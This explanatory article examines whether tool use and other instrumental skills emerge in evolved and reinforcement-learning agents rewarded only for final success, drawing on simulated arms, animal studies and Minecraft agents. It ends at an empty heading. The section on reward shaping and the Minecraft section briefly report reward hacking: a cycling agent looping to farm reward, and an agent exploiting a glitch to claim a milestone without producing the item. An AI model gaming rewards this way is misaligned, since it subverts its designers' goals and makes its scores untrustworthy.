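# Emergence of instrumental skills without direct reward in evolved and trained agents

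## The question and the basic ideas

An instrumental skill helps an agent reach the result it is selected or rewarded for, but is not itself that result. For example, knocking down fruit with a stick is an instrumental skill if only getting the fruit counts. Such skills interest artificial intelligence researchers because many developers no longer write an agent's behaviour by hand. Instead, they choose a score, often one as simple as the number of games won, and use an automatic procedure to find behaviour that scores well.

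The question is whether, and under what conditions, an agent scored only on success will also develop the skills that success requires. If it usually does, a list of what the agent was rewarded for will understate what it can do. But if difficult intermediate steps appear only when they are themselves rewarded, that list is a reasonable guide to the agent's limits.

### An agent and its policy

A convenient example is the simulated arm that Reams and Choe, of Texas A&M University, described in 2017 in *Emergence of Tool Construction in an Articulated Limb*. The arm has a fixed shoulder joint and an elbow, and it moves on a flat plane where a target and one or two stick-like tools lie at random positions. Its task is to touch the target with its free end, or hand.

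*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), an essay by researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defines the agent as only the part of a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Everything else, including the agent's body, belongs to the environment. In this example, the agent is therefore the program that turns the joints, and the arm is part of its environment.

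At each time step, this program receives eight numbers. Two are the joint angles, and two give the target's position relative to the hand (how far around it is and how much farther out). Two more give the same information for the tool nearest the hand, and the last two indicate whether a joint has reached its limit. The program returns two numbers, the changes to make to the joint angles, each at most 1.5°.

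An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does from the inputs it receives. For a game as small as noughts and crosses, the policy could be a table with one move for every position. The arm can be in far too many positions for a table, so its policy is a neural network, which is a set of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total on to other units. Changing the weights changes the policy. Some connections loop back, so earlier events can influence later movements.

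### Selection and reward

Neuroevolution uses an evolutionary algorithm to find good weights for a neural network. It starts with a population of networks with random weights. Each network controls the arm for a series of trials, and a formula combines its results into a single score. The algorithm then copies the networks with higher scores, makes small random changes to the copies, and tests the new generation the same way. A network's weights don't change during its trials, so all the improvement comes from selecting which networks to copy.

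Reinforcement learning changes an agent based on its own experience. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training method adjusts the agent's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent can receive a reward at every step, though nearly all of these rewards may be zero. The aim is to maximize total reward over time, so an action that brings no immediate reward may still be worth taking. Discounting and value functions are techniques for estimating the value of such an action.

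Fitness and reward are different, though easily confused. In nature, fitness is expected reproductive success, and no animal receives it as a signal. In an evolutionary algorithm, fitness is the score the algorithm uses to choose which candidates to copy. Reward is a number given to a learning agent during or after its actions, which the training method uses to compute changes to that agent. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal among many, which is reasonable at their level of abstraction. The mechanisms still differ, because a fitness score summarizes everything a candidate did, while a reward applies to a particular moment.

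Either number can depend on how the agent reaches a result as well as on the result itself. A designer could give the arm a point for every tool it picks up, and it would then be no surprise if the arm collected tools. Silver and colleagues point out that, in principle, a suitably chosen reward can induce any behaviour. The harder cases involve a coarse success criterion, a score that depends on the overall result of a trial or a lifetime and not on how the agent reached it. In Go, for example, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the final step, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The AI company OpenAI trained agents to play simulated hide-and-seek in an arena with movable objects, but gave them no explicit incentive to handle the objects.

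### A target at 300 units

The upper part of the arm measures 80 units and the lower part 100, so the straight arm reaches 180 units from the shoulder. Each tool is 80 units long and extends the lower part in a straight line. A tool also makes the arm clumsier close to the shoulder, because the elbow bends no more than 150° away from straight. If the lower part has length L, the hand can come no nearer to the shoulder than √(80² + L² − 2 · 80 · L · cos 30°). That gives the arm these ranges:

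| Tools held | Nearest reachable distance | Farthest reachable distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50 | 180 |
| One | about 118 | 260 |
| Two, joined end to end | about 195 | 340 |

If the target is at 300 units, the bare arm falls 120 units short and the arm with one tool falls 40 units short. Only an arm that has joined both tools can touch the target.

Consider a hypothetical learner that earns one point for touching this target and nothing for anything else. The fitness score that Reams and Choe actually used also counted how close the hand came, how quickly it got there, and whether the arm had picked up the right number of tools. What would the hypothetical learner have to discover by chance to earn its point?

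The hand must first reach the base of a tool, which attaches on contact, without any grasping. The far end of that tool then becomes the hand and must reach the base of the other tool, which also attaches automatically. After that, the elbow has to settle at about 67° from straight while the shoulder turns to the target's direction. A trial lasts up to 600 steps, which allows each joint 900° of travel, three times its full range, so the main difficulty is aimless movement rather than lack of time. A joint that took every step at full size but in a random direction would typically end up only about 37° from where it began (1.5° times the square root of 600).

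The order of the pickups can matter too. Suppose one tool lies 90 units from the shoulder and the other 150, both within reach of the bare arm. If the arm takes the nearer tool first, its range becomes 118 to 260 units, and it can still reach the second tool. If it takes the farther one first, the tool at 90 units becomes too close to reach. The arm cannot put down a tool it has picked up, so it cannot reach the target at 300 units for the rest of the trial.

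That mistake scores zero. So does taking the right tool first but narrowly missing the second, or joining both tools but swinging the wrong way. An arm that never moved would also score zero, so the score doesn't show whether a learner is one movement away from the solution or has made no progress at all.

### Two opposed expectations

Silver and colleagues propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising reward, without a separate goal for each ability. They reason that rich environments make success difficult, so an agent needs many abilities to achieve even a simple goal. A squirrel whose only goal is to keep its hunger down still has to recognise good nuts, collect them, choose where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead rivals about them. In another of their examples, an agent's only reward is +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do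 really well, it might have to understand the tides, use tools and vehicles, persuade people to help, or build a company that collects pebbles.

Silver and Sutton (2025) return to this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They suggest that even a single reward signal may be enough for broad capability if an agent optimises it effectively enough, because a simple goal in a complex environment can require many skills. They add that a step may contribute to long-term success even if it brings no immediate benefit or does harm in the short term. Picking up the first tool is an example of such a step.

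Stripped down, the argument goes as follows:

1. In this environment, no agent can score well without a certain ability.
2. This agent comes to score well.
3. Therefore this agent has the ability.

The reasoning is valid, and the arm meets the opening premise because the geometry makes it impossible to touch the target at 300 without joining two tools. But this is only true of agents that succeed, and it gives no reason to think that a learner starting from random weights will ever do so. The only claim in doubt is that the agent comes to score well.

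The opposite expectation is that the intermediate steps are too unlikely to occur unless they are rewarded. Suppose, for illustration, that an untrained arm has one chance in 100 of reaching the right tool, one in 100 of then reaching the other, and one in 100 of then finding the target. If these chances are independent, the arm touches the target about once in a million trials. Until it does, every trial scores zero, so an evolutionary algorithm has no basis for copying one network rather than another, and reinforcement learning has no reward with which to favour one action over another. If each step earned a point, and one success were enough to learn it, the whole sequence would take about 300 trials.

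Rewarding a learner for intermediate steps can make it good at the steps and bad at the task. An arm that earns points for collecting tools will collect them even when the target is 100 units away, where the bare arm could have touched it at once. After picking up one tool, the arm can no longer touch a target that close. Similarly, a chess program that earned points for capturing pieces could take pieces and lose the game. Designers therefore have good reason to hope that rewarding only the result will be enough.

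Silver and colleagues defend a weaker thesis than their title suggests, since they do not claim that a single reward at the end is always enough. They offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience a learner will need, and they accept that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. They also say that learning from a long or endless stream of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. They argue that if a learning agent can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its reward, it must ultimately produce any ability that its environment repeatedly requires. An untrained arm whose only target lies at 300 units barely meets that condition, because hardly any small adjustment improves its reward.

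*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to the DeepMind essay, raises a separate objection. It argues that some abilities, above all weighing several conflicting objectives, will not necessarily arise from maximising a single number. If that is right, a single score can leave out part of what intelligence involves, however well the agent learns. The arm has only one objective, so its problem is different. Its score does require the right ability, but the learner may never find it.

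The chance of finding this behavior depends a good deal on what else the agent encounters. If the arm and the single point for touching the target stay the same, but the target lies at 220 units in some trials, a network that happens to touch one tool and then reaches outward can now score. An evolutionary algorithm will tend to copy that network, and some of its descendants will need only one more tool contact to bring 300 units within range. The designer still gives no point for picking up a tool, but doing so now raises the score in some trials, before the harder task is solved.

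## What counts as an instrumental skill and how it is tested

If an arm can reach only 180 units on its own, it must have a tool on its end to touch a target at 220. But it may have picked up the tool by accident while sweeping at random. To call this an instrumental skill, we need a definition of the skill and a way to distinguish it from luck.

Many instrumental skills, such as a squirrel's memory for where it hid its nuts, involve no objects. But tool use is the easiest to observe, and people who study animals have argued for decades about how to define and test it.

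### Definitions of tool use

Benjamin Beck's 1980 book on animal tool behaviour gave what was long the standard definition of tool use. An animal uses a tool when it employs a loose object from its surroundings to change the form, position or condition of something else, or of itself, more efficiently. The animal must hold or carry the object during use or just before, and must be responsible for orienting it properly. A rat that presses a lever for food doesn't qualify, because the lever is part of the box.

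In *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, St. Amant and Horton (2007) argued that Beck's conditions sometimes misclassify behavior. A bird that swings a hook on an anchored string to lift out a bucket of food is surely using a tool, but it fails the condition that the object be loose. A chimpanzee that puts on a researcher's lost hat arguably meets the letter of the definition, because wearing the hat changes the chimpanzee's own condition.

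They proposed defining tool use as control over a freely manipulable external object with either of two goals. The user may want to alter a target's physical properties through a "dynamic mechanical interaction", such as a blow or a push, or to mediate the flow of information between itself and its environment or other animals. The second goal covers a wild gorilla that used a stick to test the depth of water while wading.

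Shumaker, Walkup and Beck revised Beck's definition in 2011 and accepted the point about strings. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* (Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues, 2021) quotes the revised wording, in which the object may be "unattached or manipulable attached" and the user must handle it "during or prior to use". The revision drops the word "just", so time may pass between handling a tool and benefiting from it.

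Colbourne and colleagues think the popular definitions of tool use cover too many unrelated behaviours. They recommend a narrower concept, tooling, in which the actor grasps an object and keeps hold of it while working on a target. Throwing and dropping things therefore don't count. They found 201 varieties of tool use in the catalogue by Shumaker and his co-authors, only 81 of which were tooling.

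The choice of definition affects what a theory of tool use has to explain. Haslam and Desmond (2026), in *Why Don't All Animals Use Tools?*, write that researchers still cannot predict when, why or in which animals tool use will arise. Their examples of tool users include ants, crabs, cockatoos and archerfish. An archerfish knocks insects off their perches with drops of water, which Beck counted as tool use. Under St. Amant and Horton's definition, whether this counts depends on whether a drop of water is a discrete object. The behavior isn't tooling, because the fish has let go of the water before it hits anything.

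### A marker, a ramp and an accident

The same disagreements arise over simulated agents, such as one that drops markers so that it can tell where it has already been. *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* (2005) describes a hypothetical rescue robot that does this with splashes of fluorescent paint, and classes such aids as demarcating tools, which add information to the environment. A dropped marker fits St. Amant and Horton's information clause but does not count as tooling. It fits Beck's definition only if "condition" is read loosely enough to include what the agent can later find out, the same loose reading that allowed a hat to count as a tool.

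Suppose an agent pushes a ramp against a wall and climbs it. The closest animal case is a chimpanzee that stacks boxes to reach fruit. Beck counted this as tool use, reasoning that carrying a single box and climbing on it would qualify. St. Amant and Horton did not, because the boxes stay where the chimpanzee put them. They also pointed out that Beck's original wording would no longer apply if the chimpanzee waited a long time before climbing, although nothing important had changed. In their survey *Robot tool use*, Qin, Brawer and Scassellati (2023) allow static arrangements but require the robot to secure the object to its hand or gripper. By that definition, the ramp would count if the agent grabbed and dragged it, but not if the agent nudged it along with its body.

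Accidents are harder to classify, because the definitions exclude them but give no sharp test for them. A monkey that dislodges branches as it flees, and so discourages its pursuers, isn't using tools. It is less clear whether a chimpanzee is using a tool when its stone slips from its grasp and hits the nut anyway. St. Amant and Horton treat control as a matter of degree, from accidental through incidental to controlled.

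A single observation can rarely settle how to classify a behaviour. Colbourne and colleagues describe a much-publicised report of puffins scratching themselves with sticks. The report was based on two sightings, and in the only video the stick touches the bird for less than a second. Critics suggested that the bird was scratching with its beak or shaking its head, and that the stick was there by chance.

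A loose definition and strict tests make sense for artificial agents. Tool use can mean using an object that is not part of the body to change the position or condition of something else, or to extend the agent's reach. By this definition the ramp is a tool and the marker is not, though dropping the marker is still an instrumental skill if the agent's score depends only on the final result. The definition also doesn't require us to decide whether a small neural network has goals. Some wasps pound down the earth at their nests with a pebble, and *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* describes them as having no capacity for learning, so we can infer little from tool use alone about the mechanism behind it.

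### Making a tool

Tool construction means changing or combining objects so that the product serves as a tool. *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Generation of Novel Ideas in Middle Childhood*, a psychology paper, lists four ways to do it:

- **Detach:** break a twig off a branch.
- **Subtract:** remove material, for example by stripping the leaves off the twig.
- **Reshape:** bend a straight wire into a hook.
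- **Add or combine:** slide a length of pipe over a wrench handle for more leverage, or join two short sticks into a long one.

St. Amant and Horton regard construction as preparation for tool use. When a chimpanzee knocks flakes off a stone to make a hammer, the stone is the target of the action and only later becomes a tool. An agent could therefore be good at using tools without ever making one. The simulated arm combines its two tools, but they attach on contact, so it doesn't have to fit them together.

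In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, eight crows with no experience of the task received pieces that were too short to reach some food but could be joined. Four crows joined them into working tools, and one made tools of three and four pieces when it needed them to reach the food. This contradicts Qin and colleagues, whose survey lists composite tools as unique to humans.

### Discovery and innovation

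In *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference*, Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley (2023) distinguish tool discovery, where an agent stumbles on a tool and repeats what worked, from tool innovation, where it works out in advance what sort of tool the problem calls for. They simulated both.

The world is a grid of eight rooms in two rows of four. The agent can move only between two neighbouring rooms, left and right, and has to reach a reward in one of the other six. A tool in the left room extends its reach vertically, and a tool in the right room extends it horizontally. Picking up both makes a compound tool, which the agent needs to reach a reward in a corner.

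Active inference is a theory of behaviour in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its world and uses the model to choose plans. This agent has four actions (wait, move, pick up, drop) and considers every sequence of four, or 4⁴ = 256 plans. It favours plans that score well on the sum of two quantities:

value of a plan = expected information gain + expected preference for what it will observe

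On a logarithmic scale, the designers set the agent's preference at 50 for seeing the reward and 0 for not seeing it, and they gave it no preference for holding a tool. But the information term favors untried actions, so the agent had a reason to experiment with tools before any of them had led to the reward.

One version of the agent treated "no tool", "vertical", "horizontal" and "compound" as four unrelated states. It began with no knowledge of what its actions did and practised on the rooms that need a single tool, with ten runs for each room. When the reward then moved to the northeast corner, the agent had to discover the compound tool by exploring again. At first it took about five steps on average, where three would have been enough.

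The other version described each tool by two properties, whether it extends reach horizontally and whether it extends reach vertically. After the same practice, it made the compound tool immediately and reached the northeast corner in three steps, although it had never held both tools before. It did less well in the northwest corner, where it first tested what "drop" does when it is holding nothing. With the information term switched off, it immediately took the best four-step route, which the version with four unrelated states still did not do.

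Collis and colleagues admit that they acted as "an intelligent designer" by choosing the two properties themselves. This is a large concession, because an agent that already describes tools by horizontal and vertical reach has little left to invent. The experiment still shows that the place to look for innovation is the first attempt at a corner. The two agents differ mainly there, because with enough practice the discovering agent also settles on the shortest route.

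Even an evolved agent's first attempt at a task can be misleading. A network may join two tools the first time it encounters them because the algorithm selected its ancestors on that same task for hundreds of generations.

### Taking the tool away

The simplest test is to remove the tools and see whether success falls. It is certain to fall for a target at 220 units, which the arm can't reach without tools. The test is more informative at 150 units, where the arm can touch the target with one tool or none. If the arm does equally well without tools at that distance, they contributed nothing to its success, however often it picked them up.

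A fall in success is harder to interpret because two of the arm's eight inputs describe the nearest tool. With no tool present, these inputs may take values the network has never received, and the arm could miss for that reason rather than because it lacks the tool. A dummy tool that stays in view but doesn't attach would be a better control.

Removing the tool also cannot show why the agent picked it up. An arm that always reaches for the nearest tool, wherever the target is, will fail at 220 units just as an arm that fetches a tool only for distant targets will.

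### Using a tool only when it helps

To tell those two arms apart, a tester has to include trials in which the tool is unnecessary. In an invented example with 100 trials and one tool, the target lies between 180 and 260 units away in 80 trials, so the arm needs the tool. In the other 20, the arm can reach the target without the tool. In 8 of those 20, the target is closer than 118 units, and an arm holding the tool can't touch it.

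| Invented results | Indiscriminate arm | Selective arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pickups when the tool is needed | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Targets touched when the tool is needed | 76 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Pickups when the tool is not needed | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Targets touched when the tool is not needed | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Overall success | 88% | 88% |
| Pickup rate when needed minus pickup rate when not | 0 points | 80 points |

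Success rate alone does not distinguish the two arms, which both succeed in 88% of trials. The indiscriminate arm picks up the tool every time, and its success rate is high because most of the trials need the tool. If only 20 of the 100 trials needed it, and each arm kept the same success rate in each kind of trial, the indiscriminate arm would fall to 67% and the selective arm would rise to about 90%.

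The crows that joined short pieces were selective in construction, since whether they did so depended on where the food was. *Tool making cockatoos adjust the lengths but not the widths* describes another case, in which crows with one loose stick and two more in a bundle undid the bundle only if it contained the tool they needed. The same paper also describes two crows that made tools to get food out of holes. Their first tools were about the same length whatever the depth of the hole, and only the later ones were longer for distant food, a change that averaging over all attempts would have hidden.

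Selectivity doesn't require much understanding, since the rule "if the target is beyond 180 units, fetch a tool" would pass the test perfectly. Abstaining also means little if picking up a tool carries no penalty and the tool never gets in the way, because an agent that always takes one is then making no mistake. Reams and Choe's fitness score included whether the arm had picked up the right number of tools, so they were partly rewarding selectivity directly.

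### New tasks

A transfer test puts the agent in a situation it did not train on. The active-inference agent passed an easy transfer test. It had learned to use the vertical tool with the reward above the right room, and it took the shortest route the first time the reward appeared above the left room. OpenAI also tested its hide-and-seek agents on separate transfer tasks.

Success on a new task is evidence that the agent has learned more than a fixed sequence of movements, but how much more depends on how different the new task is. An agent can fail for many reasons, such as not recognising the tool in a new colour or being physically unable to do the task. *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* therefore argues that a tester must know the subject's physical abilities and plausible goals before drawing conclusions.

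### The trap tube

In the trap-tube task, an animal must use a stick to push food away from a trap and out of a transparent tube. Many animals learn this, but they could be following a rule such as "push away from the hole". To test for this, the experimenter changes the causal relations by turning the tube upside down, which puts the trap on top and makes it harmless.

Wenke, Saunders and colleagues summarise the animal results in *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*. Most of the chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and New Caledonian crows that had learned the original task kept avoiding the harmless trap, which suggests that they were responding to how it looked. But a few chimpanzees and crows solved a different version, in which the ends were blocked and the food could only leave through a hole underneath.

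The inverted tube is weaker evidence than it first appears, because avoiding a harmless trap still gets the food, so even an animal that understood the change would have no reason to alter its habit. Failure on the original task is ambiguous too. Colbourne and colleagues discuss two studies in which great apes moved food past traps with either their fingers or a stick. Among apes new to such tasks, few of those using sticks learned to avoid the traps, unlike those using their fingers. Handling the tool seems to take up attention the ape needs to learn about the trap.

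Wenke and colleagues turned the task into a benchmark for reinforcement learning in 2019. The agent sees a 12 × 12 grid containing a tool, a tube, a trap, an exit and some food. It can move in four directions and grasp the tool when next to it. The agent cannot enter the tube, so it must use the tool to push the food through the exit. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the food and 0 if it fails to do so within 50 steps. It gets no reward for touching or moving the tool.

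With this reward alone, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method, failed in all five training runs. Wenke and colleagues then added a curiosity module, which gives the agent an internal reward for events that it predicts badly. With the module, all five runs solved the task, after an average of about 102,000 episodes. The module did not reward tool use as such, but it did reward something other than food, so the agents did not learn tool use from outcome reward alone.

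The agents that had learned this one layout failed every altered version, except when the alteration left the task unchanged. Wenke and colleagues also trained agents on tasks that combined three kinds of change. They varied the layout and the colours of the objects, and swapped the tool with another object, so something that looked like part of the tube might behave as the tool. The table gives the average share of test tasks solved over five runs, with standard deviations.

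| What varied in the test | PPO alone | PPO with curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0% | 2% ± 3 |
| Colours | 0% | 0% |
| Tool swapped | 35.5% ± 10.9 | 40.2% ± 16.9 |
| Layout and colours | 0% | 0% |
| Layout and tool swapped | 7% ± 3.6 | 29.7% ± 8.1 |
| Colours and tool swapped | 19.4% ± 3.2 | 33.1% ± 19.7 |
| All three | 4.4% ± 3.2 | 24.4% ± 9 |

The bottom row shows results on the mixture the agents trained on, where even the better method solved only about a quarter of the tasks. Much of the failure elsewhere may therefore be due to poor learning rather than poor transfer. Training also lasted at most 25.6 million steps, which is short, and Wenke and colleagues expected that the same agents might succeed with more computing power.

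The agents solved almost nothing except in tests that included a swapped tool, which were supposed to demand the most abstract reasoning. Wenke and colleagues illustrate one episode that suggests why. The movable tool replaces the bottom of the tube, and the agent pulls the tool aside and walks in to the food. If many episodes went this way, the agents may have learned to open the tube rather than to push food with a tool, and the success rate would not reveal the difference.

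The benchmark also leaves out the inverted tube, since none of its changes makes the trap harmless. Adding such a change would improve on the animal experiment if it also made the route past the trap shorter, because an agent that kept avoiding the trap would then lose time, and its habit would count as a mistake. Researchers can also look for a plan in a network's internal activity, which they can record far more completely than a crow's.

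## When an intermediate step counts as rewarded

The curious agents in the trap-tube task probably earned some of their internal reward the first time they moved the tool, because they could not yet predict what would happen. Whether they learned tool use without reward depends on whether we count this internal reward.

One way to check whether picking up a tool is rewarded is to imagine two failed trials that differ only in whether the agent picks one up. If the trial with the pickup scores higher, the scoring rule rewarded the pickup. It may have done so explicitly, through a bonus for holding tools, or indirectly, in a way the designer never intended.

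### A scale of directness

This rough scale runs from the least direct payment to the most direct:

1. Survival or reproduction only. Natural selection favours the wasps' habit of pounding earth with a pebble only if it leaves them with more offspring. Few simulations are this strict. Even in Avida, where self-copying computer programs compete, experimenters have paid the programs for simple logical operations.
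2. Final success only. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, trained agents in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft. The world gave a reward only for collecting a diamond, which first requires wood, stone and iron.
3. Success plus graded closeness or speed. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation. In the sparser of its two reward schemes, the agent lost 1 point at every step and gained 100 at the target, so a quick success scored more than a slow one.
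4. One-off payments for milestones. DreamerV3, a learning system that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, earned a point in Minecraft for the first of each of 12 items it obtained.
5. Payment for handling the tool. Nguyen and Choe (2020), in *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use in a Reaching and Dragging Task*, rewarded a simulated arm at every time step for holding a tool. A bonus for each tool call does the same for a language model.

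A score based on closeness to the target can reward picking up a tool almost as reliably as an explicit bonus would. With the target at 300 units, the bare arm from the earlier example can get no nearer than 120 units, but with one tool it can get within 40. An arm that picks up one tool and still misses can therefore outscore every arm without a tool, even though the formula has no term for tools. A speed bonus given only for success doesn't have this effect, because all failures score the same.

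The scale applies to individual skills, not whole experiments. For example, a point for obtaining a pickaxe directly rewards making the tool, but only indirectly rewards digging down to the iron.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn, but it can go wrong. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly.

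Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, usually a higher one to more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Moving to a more promising state generally earns the agent a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty of roughly the same size.

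To see why this is safe, add up the extra reward over a whole trial, discounting the later steps:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, as long as Φ is zero when the trial ends. The agent can't change where it starts, so the extra reward shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. The best policies therefore stay the best, and the cyclist gains nothing by circling, however long it does so.

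Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Suppose the target is 150 units away, close enough for the arm to touch with or without a tool. For simplicity, picking up the tool and touching the target each take one step, and γ is 0.9. The potential is 0.5 while the arm holds the tool and 0 otherwise, including after the trial ends.

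| Reward | Touch the target at once | Pick up the tool, then touch the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for touching the target | 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| The same, plus 0.5 for picking up the tool | 1 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 |
| The same as the first row, plus F | 1 | 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9 |

The simple bonus makes a pointless detour the better policy. With F, the arm gains 0.45 for the pickup but loses 0.5 on the next step, which is worth 0.45 after discounting. The gain and loss cancel, so going straight to the target remains best.

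This theorem compares finished policies and doesn't cover how a learner finds one. If the target is at 220 units, the arm needs the tool to reach it. The arm receives the 0.45 reward the first time it picks up the tool, perhaps thousands of trials before it first touches the target, and training can reinforce the pickup from then on. While the arm holds the tool without touching the target, small deductions gradually cancel the 0.45, but the arm may find the rest of the solution before they add up to the full amount.

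Many reinforcement learners store a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving F makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with Q-values based on the potential. Shaping is therefore like giving a beginner the hint that holding a tool is worth half a point. The hint can affect what the beginner tries first, but experience eventually corrects it.

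The effect of rewarding intermediate steps differed between the two tasks. With the crystal, the agent learned more slowly under the sparse scheme than under one that also scored the direction and size of its movements, but it reached the same final performance. For the diamond task, Creus Castanver and colleagues used a language model to write a list of sub-goals with a reward for each, and they argue that a well-designed list preserves the best policy of the original task. An agent trained by PPO with the diamond reward alone made minimal progress, while the agent with the sub-goal rewards consistently completed the whole sequence. The successful agent also received a description of its current sub-goal, so the rewards alone may not explain the difference.

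Even shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged can determine whether a skill appears within the available training time. A shaped step therefore counts as rewarded for the question of emergence, whether or not the shaping preserves the best policies.

### An arm that earned something at every stage

Nguyen and Choe describe their reward as involving minimal shaping. Their arm has three joints and a gripper and moves in a simulation with gravity and friction. An object lies out of its reach, and the arm must use a T-shaped, L-shaped or I-shaped tool to drag the object to the bottom of the arena within 500 time steps. The controller works from images and from the positions and speeds of its joints. At each step, it receives a reward for the most advanced stage it has reached:

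| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gripper away from the tool's handle | up to 0.125, more when closer |
| Gripper at the handle | 0.125 |
| Gripper holding the handle | 0.25, plus up to 1.25 for bringing the tool's tip near the object |
| Tip at the object, with the tool still in the gripper | 1.5, plus up to 1.5 more depending on distance |
| Object at the bottom of the arena | 300, plus 3 for every unused time step |

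The arm thus received reward for reaching the tool, for grasping it and for touching the object with it. These rewards recur at every step, but the final reward makes finishing better than delaying to collect them. With n steps left, finishing yields 300 + 3n, while holding the tip at the object yields at most 3n. The reward design is careful but hardly minimal, and it gives no evidence that an arm would learn to fetch a tool without being rewarded for doing so.

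Over 100 episodes with each tool, the trained arm succeeded 62% of the time with the T-shaped tool, 50% with the L-shaped tool and 45% with the I-shaped tool. Most of the failures Nguyen and Choe observed came from a poor grasp, although grasping had earned reward throughout training.

Only the way the arm used the tool was not rewarded. The I-shaped tool has no hook, and in 71% of its successes the arm reached well past the object and made a wide sweep, which kept the object from slipping off the end. In 11% it swung the tool at the object like a bat. Sometimes it threw the tool at the object, even though letting go meant losing the reward for holding it.

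Some of these behaviours are rare. Hitting made up 11% of the 45 successes with the I-shaped tool, or five episodes. The arm also threw that tool five times and the L-shaped tool once. Nguyen and Choe suggest that a throw may happen when the grip is weak and the arm is about to drop the tool. If so, the throw is closer to a lucky accident than to a skill.

When the hook of the L-shaped tool pointed away from the object, the arm used the tool in one of two ways. It either swept with the straight side, as it did with the I-shaped tool, or moved the hook around to the far side of the object, as if the tool were T-shaped. The paper's text gives 60% for sweeping and 40% for hooking, but its table reverses these figures. The table is probably right, because the text also divides the hooking cases into 52.5% with the object in the upper arena and 7.5% with it in the lower, which add up to 60%. However,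 the text bases these figures on 20 successful episodes, and 52.5% of 20 is not a whole number.

### The Minecraft diamond

DreamerV3 was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a designed curriculum. It learns a model of the game and improves its policy on sequences imagined with that model. Hafner and colleagues describe the rewards as sparse. They are sparse compared with a reward at every step, but the agent still received rewards between starting with an empty inventory and collecting a diamond.

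The agent earned one point each, once per episode, for a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each heart restored. One of its inputs showed which items it had already obtained. The agent was therefore rewarded for making all three pickaxes, the only tools on the route.

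The agent had to learn the steps between milestones without direct reward. An iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots, for example, but only the first ingot earns a point. The agent had to keep collecting an item after it stopped earning points, because the next milestone required more of it. This is an instrumental skill by any reasonable definition, although the next reward is never very far away.

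DreamerV3 found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs. Even by the end of training, it obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, which lasted up to 30 minutes of game time. Three other learning algorithms were rewarded for the same milestones, and some got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. The milestone rewards were therefore not enough by themselves. Since every algorithm received them, the comparison can't show whether DreamerV3 would have succeeded without them.

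A milestone reward also depends on the program that detects the milestone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that exploited a glitch to collect the reward for making a crafting table without producing a usable one. This lowered its total score, because without a working table the agent couldn't obtain the more complex items. Rewards for later milestones can thus correct for an error in detecting an earlier one, at least if the agent gets far enough for the lost rewards to affect what it learns.

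Later systems still had help with intermediate steps, but in other forms. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its designers labelled 20 tasks in the recordings, each with its own reward, and at test time a fixed series of prompts led the agent from one task to the next. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its hour-long episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate isn't directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had twice as long and had to craft items with mouse and keyboard, while DreamerV3 had ready-made crafting actions.

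*Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently. A general-purpose vision-language model writes instructions, and a smaller controller, trained in the game, carries them out. The controller still learns partly from the game's rewards, but the plan comes from a model whose training data presumably included a good deal about Minecraft. Of these systems, only the plain PPO agent of Creus Castanver and colleagues had to learn everything from the diamond reward alone, and it made very little progress.

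### Pigeons that moved a box

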